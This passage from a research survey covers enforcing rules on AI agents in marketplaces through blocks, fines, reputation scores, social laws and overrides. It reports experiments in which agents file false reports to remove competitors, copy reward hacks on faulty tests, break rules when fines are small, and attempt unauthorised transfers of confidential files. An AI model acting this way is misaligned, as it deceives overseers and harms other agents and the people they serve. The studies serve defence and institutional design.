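Hyland-Wood and colleagues also examined who controls the system that punishes, by dividing the agents among three organisations and letting one of them run the central server. When that organisation cheated, the server let through 71 crimes by that organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of their false accusations. A system agent without discretion therefore ends the chain of punishers only if the participants can verify that it follows the published rules. When each organisation checked the record for itself, the same attempts to cheat produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

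### Agents that file false reports

Participants can abuse sanctions even when the operator is honest. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, a study from July 2026, let agents report one another for breaking rules in three simulated settings:

- Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for users' votes. The rules banned deceptive claims, among other things.
- Chatbots competed in pairs to give the better answer to a user's request, under rules against harmful or misleading answers.
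- Fishing agents shared a lake whose stock could collapse if they caught too much.

Half the agents in each simulation were misaligned. The researchers prompted some to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system. Others ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings.

At first, any report led to the immediate removal of the accused agent. In the marketing and chatbot settings, misaligned agents trained on bad data soon used this against their competitors by filing many false reports, though nobody had instructed them to. The system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that overfish.

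Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. A small language model could check each report before the system acted on it (Checked). The system could also remove any agent whose report failed the check (Backfire), but this punished an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie. The other two gave each agent a reliability score,

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + φ)

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check and φ is a penalty for those that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. When agents report somebody, the system adds up their scores and checks the accusation only if the total reaches 2/3. A single new agent can therefore trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record needs others to support its accusation.

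In the simpler version, RepVote, φ is the number of false reports. An agent can return to its starting score by filing two accurate reports for every false one, so a liar can keep its influence by mixing in honest reports. In the stricter version, EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3 to φ, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. One false report lowers a new agent's score from 2/3 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To return to 2/3, the agent needs a total of 6 accurate reports if it has filed one false report, 18 if it has filed two and 36 if it has filed three. An agent that files 300 reports and never lets its score drop below 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

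The researchers tested each method with four kinds of misaligned agents in each setting, for twelve combinations. They compared how many rule-breakers and how many compliant agents each method removed over 15 rounds. In the table, a score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Worst of 12 results | Best of 12 results |
|---|---|---|
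| Remove every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote never had the highest peak performance, but it had the best worst-case performance, which matters most to an operator who doesn't know what kind of agents will join. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best method wrongly removed compliant agents at half the rate of the original system while catching the same share of violators. In the marketing setting with aggressive agents, Backfire caught about as many violators as EscRepVote but wrongly removed roughly twice as many compliant agents. These error rates depend on another language model's judgements of who broke the rules, which matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents.

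The experiment measured how accurately each method removed violators, not whether the threat of removal made agents behave better. But removal protects the other agents even when it deters nobody, because an expelled agent can no longer act. That protection is weaker in an open marketplace if the agent's principal can register it again under a new name, with a fresh score of 2/3.

### Cheating that spreads after a rejection

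Sanctions that work through reputation need a record that others can read. Vaid (November 2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that such a record can also spread the violations it records. Agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

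In an experiment by Vaid, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then added an AI agent as a reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record cheated too (59 of 172).

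Another experiment tested something closer to a published sanction. The record listed a cheat as accepted, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. The note cut copying from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied the method after reading that it had led to a penalty.

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Many mentioned acceptance in their written reasoning, and a sentence saying that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 agents cheat without seeing an example. But permission can't explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a working method they might not have found themselves. A public punishment can therefore raise the expected penalty for a violation while showing other agents how to commit it.

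Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings about the faulty test. Three rounds after the first effects appeared, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted it.

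Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The agents faced no stated penalty of their own, so the study doesn't show how they would have responded to a direct fine.

Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach other agents before then. A marketplace could similarly publish a seller's lower rating without describing how the seller cheated. Buyers would still know whom to avoid, but they couldn't examine the evidence and would have to trust the operator's judgement. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

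## Does forcing or fining people make them cooperate less?

Software agents work for people, who can reprogram an agent or take it out of a marketplace. Whether forcing or fining agents reduces cooperation therefore depends partly on how those people react. The best-known evidence that such control can reduce cooperation comes from a laboratory game with a forced minimum and a field study of fines at day-care centres.

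### A forced minimum in the laboratory

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied a two-player game that resembles regimentation. The players, here called the worker and the employer, play once. The worker starts with 120 points and the employer with none. The worker chooses how many points to give up, and the employer receives two points for each. For example, a worker who gives up 25 points keeps 95, and the employer gets 50.

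Before the worker chose a transfer, the employer could either set a minimum that the worker could not go below or leave the worker free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Each worker named a transfer for both cases, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's choices with and without control.

| Minimum | Average transfer when left free | Average transfer when controlled | Controlled transfer above the minimum |
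|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 5.4 |

Most workers gave less when the employer imposed a minimum transfer. Imposing a minimum of 5 halved the average transfer, but imposing a minimum of 20 made little difference.

The minimum makes selfish workers give more and generous workers give less. Suppose half the workers would freely give 50 points and the other half nothing, for an average of 25. A minimum of 5 raises the selfish half to 5, but if the generous half drops to 20 in response, the average falls to 12.5. A higher minimum gets more from the selfish half, so it can offset a larger drop among the generous. Any minimum above 27 would have produced a higher average than free workers gave in the table, even if every controlled worker had given only the minimum.

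Weak control is therefore the kind most likely to backfire. When the software in the electronic fish auction charges a buyer the full price, the payment doesn't depend on the buyer's goodwill. The risk is greater when software compels only part of what matters. A camera marketplace could force sellers to book a courier by Friday and still depend on them to pack the camera carefully.

### What later experiments found

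The effect has held up, but it is often smaller than in the original experiment. FORRT's replication catalogue, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists one replication, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012), who ran the experiment four more times and added an extension. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the catalogue classes the outcome as mixed. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) review this research in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* and note that the lost effort did not always cancel the benefits of control.

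Their review also reports that the effects of monitoring depend on the conditions. In one experiment, workers responded well to low and moderate monitoring. In another, the negative effects disappeared when workers saw the monitoring as legitimate. Fewer people reduced their effort online than in the laboratory. But the most motivated workers reacted worst, and some workers improved on whatever the employer monitored while doing worse on everything else. The last result is the most worrying for a marketplace, where sellers might improve on what is monitored but pack goods carelessly.

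The effect of control may also depend on whether people deal with each other repeatedly. *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (2021) tested monitoring in teams whose members did so, and found no significant costs of control. Monitoring helped team members learn what kind of partner they had. The paper attributes the difference from Falk and Kosfeld's result to the fact that their players met only once. Traders in a marketplace could be in either situation, since some deal with the same partner every week and others never meet again.

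Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's own experiment compared control by a person with control by software. Participants had 90 seconds to place sliders at the midpoint of a line, and both the worker and the employer earned 12 points for each correct one. Control meant that a worker who correctly placed fewer than a minimum number of sliders earned nothing. In some pairs the employer decided whether to apply the minimum, and in others an algorithm decided at random on the employer's behalf.

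Control by the employer raised performance, and stricter minimums didn't reduce it. Control by the algorithm had no effect on it. But workers whom a human employer had controlled were less likely to entrust that employer with any money in a later game. Workers in this experiment could miss the minimum and lose their pay, so the minimum was a sanction, whereas Falk and Kosfeld's workers could not go below theirs. The experiment therefore shows that people can work harder under a threat and still trust the person making it less, but it doesn't overturn Falk and Kosfeld's result about force.

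### Fines at the day-care centres

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents came late. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came ten or more minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

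The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the figures for individual centres.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

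Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high afterwards. The fine was small compared with a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent with a good reason to be late would have paid it. That can explain why a fine fails to reduce lateness, but not why lateness increased.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and conclude that they can't tell from their data which is right. One is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they came late too often. Suppose a parent gains 12 shekels' worth of time by coming late but sees a 2% chance that the centre will expel the child, which would cost the family 1,000 shekels. The expected loss is 20 shekels, more than the gain, so the parent comes on time. If the new fine convinces the parent that losing 10 shekels is the worst that can happen,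 the parent comes late. Removing the fine doesn't bring back the fear of expulsion, which fits the last row of the table.

The paper's title comes from the other explanation. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt that they shouldn't take advantage. Afterwards, they could see the extra time as a service with a price and buy as much as they liked. This explains why lateness rose, but it less easily explains why lateness stayed high once the fine was removed and the teacher's help was a favour again. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a norm that something once sold remains a commodity.

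In their follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini again used ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose once more under a 10-shekel fine, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were already often late. The repeated result is reassuring, but the same researchers ran both studies in the same kind of day-care centre.

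In contrast, lateness fell after a French city began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres. The city had involved parents in planning the fine and explained that lateness caused trouble for the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. These features would counteract both causes that Gneezy and Rustichini proposed, since parents still had something worse to fear and the city had told them that lateness was wrong, not merely expensive. Because the city did all of this at once, nobody can tell which part reduced lateness.

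Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, tested the price explanation more directly. Participants could take money from another player, and some faced a penalty, either a fee before taking or a fine of the same size afterwards. The fee reduced the amount taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. If paying made people feel entitled to take, the fee should have increased taking. The result is therefore some evidence against the price explanation, although the fee and the fine differed in timing as well as meaning.

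### Distrust, prices and lost choice

A forced minimum can't act as a price, because nobody can pay to go below it, so Falk and Kosfeld's result must have another explanation. When asked, most of the workers who had reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a loss of autonomy.

These two reactions, resentment at losing a choice and resentment at being distrusted, usually occur together, but only the second should depend on who imposes the control. Several experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. De Chiara, in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies*, found stronger negative reactions when a direct superior imposed control than when a more distant one did. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found that control had hidden costs even when both sides stood to gain from the same outcome, but that impersonal rules reduced those costs.

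Part of the gap may also come from workers rewarding trust rather than punishing control. *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (Burdin, Halliday and Landini, 2017) compared control by the employer with control by a third party. Workers put in more effort when the employer chose not to control them than when the third party made the same choice. A worker who gives 25 points when free and 12 under a minimum may therefore be grateful for the freedom as well as offended by the minimum.

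When a marketplace's software applies the same limits to everyone, the limits aren't a judgment of any particular seller, so they should cause less offence than a buyer who singles out one seller for special checks. But if the operator never had the option of trusting a seller, the seller has no reason to be grateful. Regimentation of this kind probably avoids most of the resentment but also gives up some of the voluntary effort that visible trust can produce.

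### From people to their software

A program with fixed instructions can't take offence, so if a marketplace forces a seller's agent to book a courier, the agent won't pack the camera less carefully in response. Distrust and loss of choice can affect the system only through the principal, who may rewrite the agent to do the bare minimum or move it to another marketplace, as some traders may have done after Hyperliquid's forced closures in October 2025. Principals also have fewer occasions to feel slighted than the workers in these experiments, because they may never notice a limit that their agent meets thousands of times a day.

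An agent doesn't need feelings to treat a fine as a price. If it compares gains with penalties, it will pay a fine of 10 to gain 12, and if it learns from experience, it can discover that nothing worse than the fine follows. For an agent that only makes this comparison, introducing a fine should increase violations only if it lowers the penalty the agent expects, as with the parent who feared expulsion. Language models are harder to predict, since they may also follow a rule simply because somebody has stated it.

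### Language models that read about a fine

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, looked for the day-care effect in twelve language models. Each model played a purchasing assistant instructed to keep costs down. The assistant had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, and an environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest one with the environmental certificate charged $5,200, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

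Some versions of the instructions didn't mention a penalty. Others described a small fine ($2,400, with an audit unlikely), a medium one ($4,800, with an audit possible) or a large one ($7,200, with an audit likely). The regulation was also worded either as a command, with the state "requiring" certified suppliers, or neutrally, with only a mention that a regulation covered such purchases. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

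| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Under the command, Gemma 4 also fell, from 100% to 48%, but GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 stayed at 100%. Each figure comes from at most 25 answers, so a drop of about ten points could be chance, but the large drops are too big for that. Gemini returned to 100% when the command came with the large fine. This fits ordinary deterrence, since a $7,200 fine outweighs a $2,400 saving if the chance of an audit is above one third.

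Okamoto and colleagues treat this as the day-care effect in machines, in which a penalty leads the model to weigh the costs and benefits of breaking a rule instead of treating the violation as forbidden. But their small-fine message also said that an audit was unlikely, whereas the parents in Haifa knew that the teacher would notice if they were late. A model that had assumed strict enforcement would have learned from the message that enforcement was lax. The experiment therefore shows that information about weak penalties can reduce compliance, but not whether the models regarded the fine as a price. The researchers also did not withdraw the fine to see whether compliance recovered.

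Telling models about actual enforcement had the opposite effect. With the small fine and neutral wording, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when its instructions also included the news that another company had been fined. For models like Gemini and Gemma, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of penalties out of the instructions. The operator of an open marketplace can't do that, because outsiders write the agents' instructions and penalties have to be public to deter anyone, but the operator can publish the fines it has collected.

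Stronger models may be less likely to break rules and pay the fines. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approvals, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 committed no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 and paid $51,750 in fines. However, this only compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how any of them would have behaved without fines.

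Nobody appears to have published a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game with language models as the workers, so how a model would respond to an employer who imposes a minimum is an open question. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies whether models will make a costly effort that mainly benefits a teammate, but it keeps the payment rules fixed.

Human results are a poor guide to how models respond to force or fines. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of the money already spent on it. The effect is about 35 percentage points in people, but the study found essentially none in the models under any condition. The models' training data may also include the classic experiments on force and fines, so a model that gave less under a forced minimum might only be reproducing the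 human behavior they describe.

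## How can a designer keep a system predictable and still allow violations?

A designer can combine force, fines and freedom in the same system, although experiments usually compare them as alternatives. They can restrict agents only as far as coordination requires, judge violations by the reasons behind them, revise rules that work badly, and let somebody lift a block in a particular case.

### Social laws for robots

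In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) mention a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could prevent collisions by planning every movement, but would have to reprogram the robots whenever one joined or left. Alternatively, the robots could move as they liked and negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might have to negotiate at every step.

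Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a compromise called a social law, a set of restrictions that the designer fixes in advance for every agent. For example, a law might require every robot to keep to the right of each path. Each programmer gives up some possible routes but can then rely on the other robots to keep right.

They compare two social laws for a warehouse, which they represent as a grid of *n* by *n* points with *m* robots. The first law works even if the robots can't sense one another. Every robot moves constantly along the same winding route, which passes through every point and returns to its start. The robots never collide, but a robot may need about *n*² steps to reach a neighboring point, and its programmer has nothing left to decide.

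The second law assumes that a robot can detect others one step away and that there are few robots for the size of the grid (*m* grows no faster than the square root of *n*). Its main rules are:

- Main roads divide the warehouse into square blocks, each 2*m* points wide.
- Every main road is one-way, and neighbouring parallel roads run in opposite directions.
- The robot that reaches a junction first goes first.
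- A robot can turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the main roads.
- Inside a block, all robots enter at the same point and follow a prescribed pattern of moving and waiting that keeps them apart.

Under this law, a robot can complete a journey that would take *t* steps in an empty warehouse in about *t* + 2*n* steps, plus an amount that matters less and less as the grid grows. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, a journey of 1,000 steps would take roughly 3,000, whereas under the first law it could take a million. The robots still never collide, and each programmer can decide where their robot goes and in what order.

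Both guarantees assume that every robot obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz ask how vulnerable the system would be to robots that don't, but leave the question open. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that some laws may be irrational for self-interested agents to follow, and looks for stable laws that give no agent a reason to deviate. If no such law exists, the designer still has to choose between regimentation and sanctioning. The warehouse could put a barrier at the wrong end of a one-way road, or fine the owners of robots that enter there.

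### How hard is it to find a good law?

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (*a*, φ), where *a* is an action and φ describes the states in which the law forbids it. In the warehouse, *a* might be "move left" and φ "the robot is on a road that runs to the right". The designer also lists the focal states, the situations agents should be able to travel between. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever lawful actions the other agents take.

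Each ban makes the other agents more predictable but also removes some of an agent's own plans. For example, a ban on all movement would prevent every collision between robots, but it would also prevent them from reaching their destinations.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. This matters less because the designer only has to solve the problem once, before the system starts. When each state allows only a few transitions, a fast method exists if there are few focal states, the plans between them are short, and those plans follow a predictable sequence of states. Dropping any of these three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again.

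In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer let a law's conditions refer to what groups of agents could bring about by acting together. They proved that synthesizing such laws is still NP-complete, so designers can use more expressive laws without moving to a harder complexity class.

The designer of an open system doesn't know the agents' private goals, but can list focal states that every participant should be able to reach. In the camera marketplace, these might include having listed a camera, having received payment and having left the site with no debts.

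### Minimal and simple laws

Many useful laws may exist for the same system. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law allows everything it allows and more. Their example is a ring of stations around which robots move one station at a time. The simplest useful law makes every robot move clockwise at every step. A less restrictive one contains only two bans:

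- A robot can't stay where it is if the station behind it is occupied.
- A robot can't move backwards unless the two stations behind it are both free.

These bans prevent collisions. If a robot is directly behind another, the one in front has to move forward out of its way. If one free station separates them, the robot in front can't back into that station, so the robot behind can safely take it. On a ring of 12 stations, a robot that wants to reach the station just behind it needs 11 steps under the first law but only one under the second, provided the two stations behind it are free.

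Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that the second law is minimal. They value minimal laws because agents' goals and surroundings change, and an agent with more lawful options can adapt without waiting for a new law. A minimal law deletes no transition unnecessarily, which partly addresses the worry about good outcomes that nobody foresaw. But the law is minimal only for the goals the designer wrote down. If the designer of the park forgot about heart attacks, even a minimal ban on vehicles could keep out the ambulance.

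Minimal laws can also be hard to find. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that even deciding whether a designer can lift a single ban and still have a useful law is NP-hard. They give a fast algorithm for the special case where each agent's original goal is to follow a fixed plan. The algorithm bans only actions that would prevent another agent from following its plan.

Removing restrictions can also make a law harder to follow. A robot on the ring needs working sensors to know whether the two stations behind it are free, whereas a robot that always moves clockwise needs none. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz compare this with overtaking on a country road. Drivers can normally overtake when the opposite lane is clear, but at night with unreliable headlamps a complete ban may be safer. Similarly, letting agents in a marketplace sell anything legal in the buyer's country would restrict them less than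 a fixed list of goods, but every agent would have to know every country's laws.

### Four types of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues start from the view that an intelligent agent should sometimes break a rule on purpose. They distinguish four types of intentional violation, each with its own response.

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Punish it, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
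| Justified exception | A driverless taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the violation but waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that teach breast self-examination, and accept being banned | Punish it, and log it as a reason to consider changing the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to afford the fines | Punish it, and ignore it when considering reforms |

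Another of their exceptions involves a robot guide dog. The user tells the dog to go forward at a crossing when the light is green, but the dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. This violates the norm of obeying the user, but going forward could have killed the user.

Slavkovik and colleagues describe how an institution would handle each case:

1. The institution records the event and works out which norms applied and whether the agent violated any of them.
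2. If information is missing or inconsistent, the institution tries to fill the gaps.
3. If the agent offers a justification, the institution checks it. It waives the penalty if the justification is valid and its policy allows a waiver.
4. Otherwise, it classifies the violation. A valid excuse makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public protest, a valid explanation and a willingness to accept the penalty. Trolling requires publicity, the lack of any stated reason, and signs that the agent is being provocative and wants to be punished. Everything else counts as a direct violation.
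5. The institution responds according to the type. If new evidence changes the classification later, it records the change.

A waiver leaves the norm in place and the violation on record, so other drivers can still expect taxis to keep to the limit, and the institution can see how often emergencies occur. Speed limiters would have held both taxis to the limit and delayed the sick passenger.

Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. They argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the proposal's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. That is doubtful, because even a small experiment could measure how often the institution misclassifies violations. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and leave appeals to future work.

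### Reasons that agents can fake

The two taxis look the same to a speed camera. Only the stated reason distinguishes them, so the owner of the first taxi could avoid a fine by inventing a sick passenger. At a minimum, Slavkovik and colleagues' institution checks that the reason is relevant, fits the agent's account of events and doesn't conflict with reliable evidence. A made-up story about a passenger can pass this check if nobody else could see into the taxi.

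Penalties for lying deter false claims only if the institution investigates often enough. Suppose the fine for speeding is 100, and a taxi that falsely claims an emergency pays nothing unless an investigation exposes the lie. If the institution investigates a share *c* of claims, always finds the truth, and adds a penalty *F* for lying, a false claim costs *c*(100 + *F*) on average, while admitting the offence costs 100. If the institution investigates one claim in ten, lying is cheaper unless *F* is at least 900, but if it investigates half, an *F* of 100 is enough.

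Evidence that the agent doesn't control, such as a hospital's record of when the passenger arrived, would be better. This would work well for the taxi but badly for the guide dog, because the dangerous car drives off and there may be no witness. An institution that demanded proof from the dog would punish the kind of disobedience it wants. But the dog gains nothing by inventing a car, so the institution could demand less proof from agents that wouldn't profit from a false claim.

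Faking civil disobedience is less tempting because the agent is still penalized, but it gets the agent's complaint into the reform log. A seller who wanted weaker refund rules could break them through dozens of accounts and file a protest from each. As with false reports against competitors, the operator has to consider who is behind the messages, for example by counting principals instead of accounts. A troll could also get into the log by inventing a plausible reason for its violation, because only agents that give no reason are classed as trolls.

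### Revising rules while the system runs

A log of violations is useful only if somebody acts on it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives an example of a rule that defeats its own purpose. A designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on a 10-kilometre road, but the speed limit is 15 kilometres an hour, with a fine of €10,000, so a car that obeys takes at least 40 minutes.

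The designer could relax the rule by raising the limit to 20, which lets a car finish in 30 minutes, or by applying the limit only in heavy traffic. The paper also suggests cutting the fine to €5, so that more cars break the limit. This would achieve the goal but, unlike raising the limit, it would make the system less predictable, because drivers could no longer tell how fast others were likely to go.

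A program can make such revisions automatically. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019), in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*, simulated cars on a two-lane ring road with a speed limit. The system's goals were short journeys and few stationary cars. The program recorded how often cars broke the limit and whether the system met its goals. It used these records to learn whether compliance helped in each of four conditions (light or heavy traffic, with or without an obstacle), then adjusted the fine for each condition.

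Four possible fines in each of four conditions gave 256 combinations. The best method estimated how much the rate of violations needed to change, and found a successful combination after about 5 steps on average. A method that estimated only whether violations should rise or fall needed about 15. Three methods that ignored what the program had learned needed between 31 and 209 steps.

Unusually, one of their tests compared full compliance with partial compliance. Most drivers were cautious, and the limit was 3 metres a second, or about 11 kilometres an hour. The highest fine made every driver willing to comply, but only 10 of the 256 combinations met the target, and all 10 required some cars to break the limit. In light traffic with an obstacle, for example, the violation rate had to be between 9% and 17%. This is better evidence that violations can help than the other traffic simulations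 provide. But the limit was so low that a higher one might have worked just as well. The program also knew how much each type of driver would pay to speed and detected every violation, and the operator of an open system can't rely on being able to do either.

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to revise a rule without knowing what agents want. It uses recorded journeys that a person or another program has labelled good or bad. The rule may be too strict if it forbids good journeys, or too lax if it allows bad ones. The method generates many revised rules and picks the one that best matches the labels.

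They tested the method on a simulated 10-kilometre stretch of motorway, counting a journey as good if it had low carbon dioxide emissions and took less than 450 seconds. One hundred randomly chosen speed rules classified 54% of journeys correctly on average. Candidate revisions averaged only 39% to 45%, depending on the type of revision, so the method depends heavily on choosing well among them. The rules it chose were significantly more accurate than the originals.

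A quarter of the simulated drivers ignored the rules, and their journeys provided evidence about the prohibited behaviour. A regimented system produces no such evidence, but its operator could get some by lifting a rule for a small random group of agents and comparing their results with everyone else's.

Revising rules automatically has risks in an open system. Sellers who want a later shipping deadline could ship late only when the buyer is unlikely to mind, so that late shipping looks harmless in the data. Frequent changes would also make the rules unpredictable. An operator can limit both problems by having a person review each proposed change and by announcing in advance when changes will take effect.

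### Lifting a block in a particular case

Changing a rule takes time and affects everyone. An override lets somebody with the right authority lift a block in a single case. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, tested language-model agents in a setting that allowed such overrides. An agent at one organisation had a confidential file and a task to finish. A specialist at another organisation could produce a better result, but the file could go there only with approval or, in some cases, after authorised removal of sensitive content.

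A software guard that checked the file's original restrictions and any recorded approval blocked forbidden transfers in 51 of 384 runs. In 44 of those 51, the agent went on to finish the task lawfully. A weaker guard that checked only the file's current label let through 22 violations. Some ordinary conversions changed that label to "allowed". An override should therefore depend on a recorded decision by someone with authority, not on a label the agent can change.

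Clear instructions worked as well as the better guard in this test. Agents with a detailed written rule attempted no violations in 384 runs. The operator of an open marketplace can publish such a rule but can't make outsiders put it in their agents' instructions. Approval was always available in the experiment, so the results don't show how well a reviewer would separate good requests from bad ones.

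The reviewer's accuracy largely determines whether an override is worth having. In the earlier courier example, a reliable unlisted courier raised the total payoff by 6 and an unreliable one lowered it by 6. Suppose an employee reviews each request, which lowers the total payoff by 1, and judges 90% of couriers correctly. If half the requested couriers are reliable, the override raises the total payoff by an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 1.4 per request. If fewer than about 27% are reliable, the override lowers the total payoff.

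If a wrong approval causes a loss of 300 instead of 6, the override loses about 2.7 per request, even when 80% of requests are good. Requiring two employees to approve turns this into a gain of about 1.3, because both would have to make the same mistake. This assumes they judge independently. If the second employee trusts the first, the second review adds work without preventing mistakes.

A guide dog can't wait for a review before disobeying a dangerous command. In urgent cases, the system can let the agent act first and justify itself afterwards, as Slavkovik and colleagues' waiver does. This is reasonable if the institution can repair or compensate for the harm from a false emergency. If it can't, it is safer to speed up the review than to let the agent explain itself later.

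### Where the controls can go

Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, organise the design options by what a control does, where it sits and how centralised it is. A control can regiment a rule, sanction violations or adapt the rule to new circumstances. It can sit in any of four places, or in several at once:

- **The organisation:** the marketplace's server refuses late bids.
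- **The agents:** agents monitor and sanction one another. In a bottling plant described in an earlier paper by Yan and colleagues, one agent counts how many times in a row a valve agent has violated its norm. Below a set number it orders the valve to adjust its flow, and from that number on it orders the valve to clean itself.
- **The environment:** a parcel locker opens only with the buyer's code, or a speed camera records passing cars.
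- **The interaction:** the protocol for messages between agents leaves no way to express a forbidden request.

A single central component applies rules consistently but can become overloaded, especially if it has to monitor agents and punish violations as well as block them. Distributed components share the work, but their decisions may conflict. Yan and colleagues recommend combining central rules with the agents' own decisions in complex settings such as smart cities, where no organisation can prescribe what to do in every situation.

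### Sorting one marketplace's rules

The camera marketplace needs a mix of these methods. Once its operator knows which rules software can guarantee, five questions help the operator decide which of those rules to enforce that way. The table lists the answers for eight rules.

| Rule | Can the operator undo the harm? | Can it detect a violation? | Does the rule need judgement? | How sure is the operator of the rule? | Cost of checking | Method |
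|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids close at noon | Mostly | Always | No | Very | Very low | Regiment |
| Nobody sells the same listing twice | Partly | Always | No | Very | Very low | Regiment |
| The winner pays from a deposit | Yes, by refund | Always | No | Very | Very low | Regiment |
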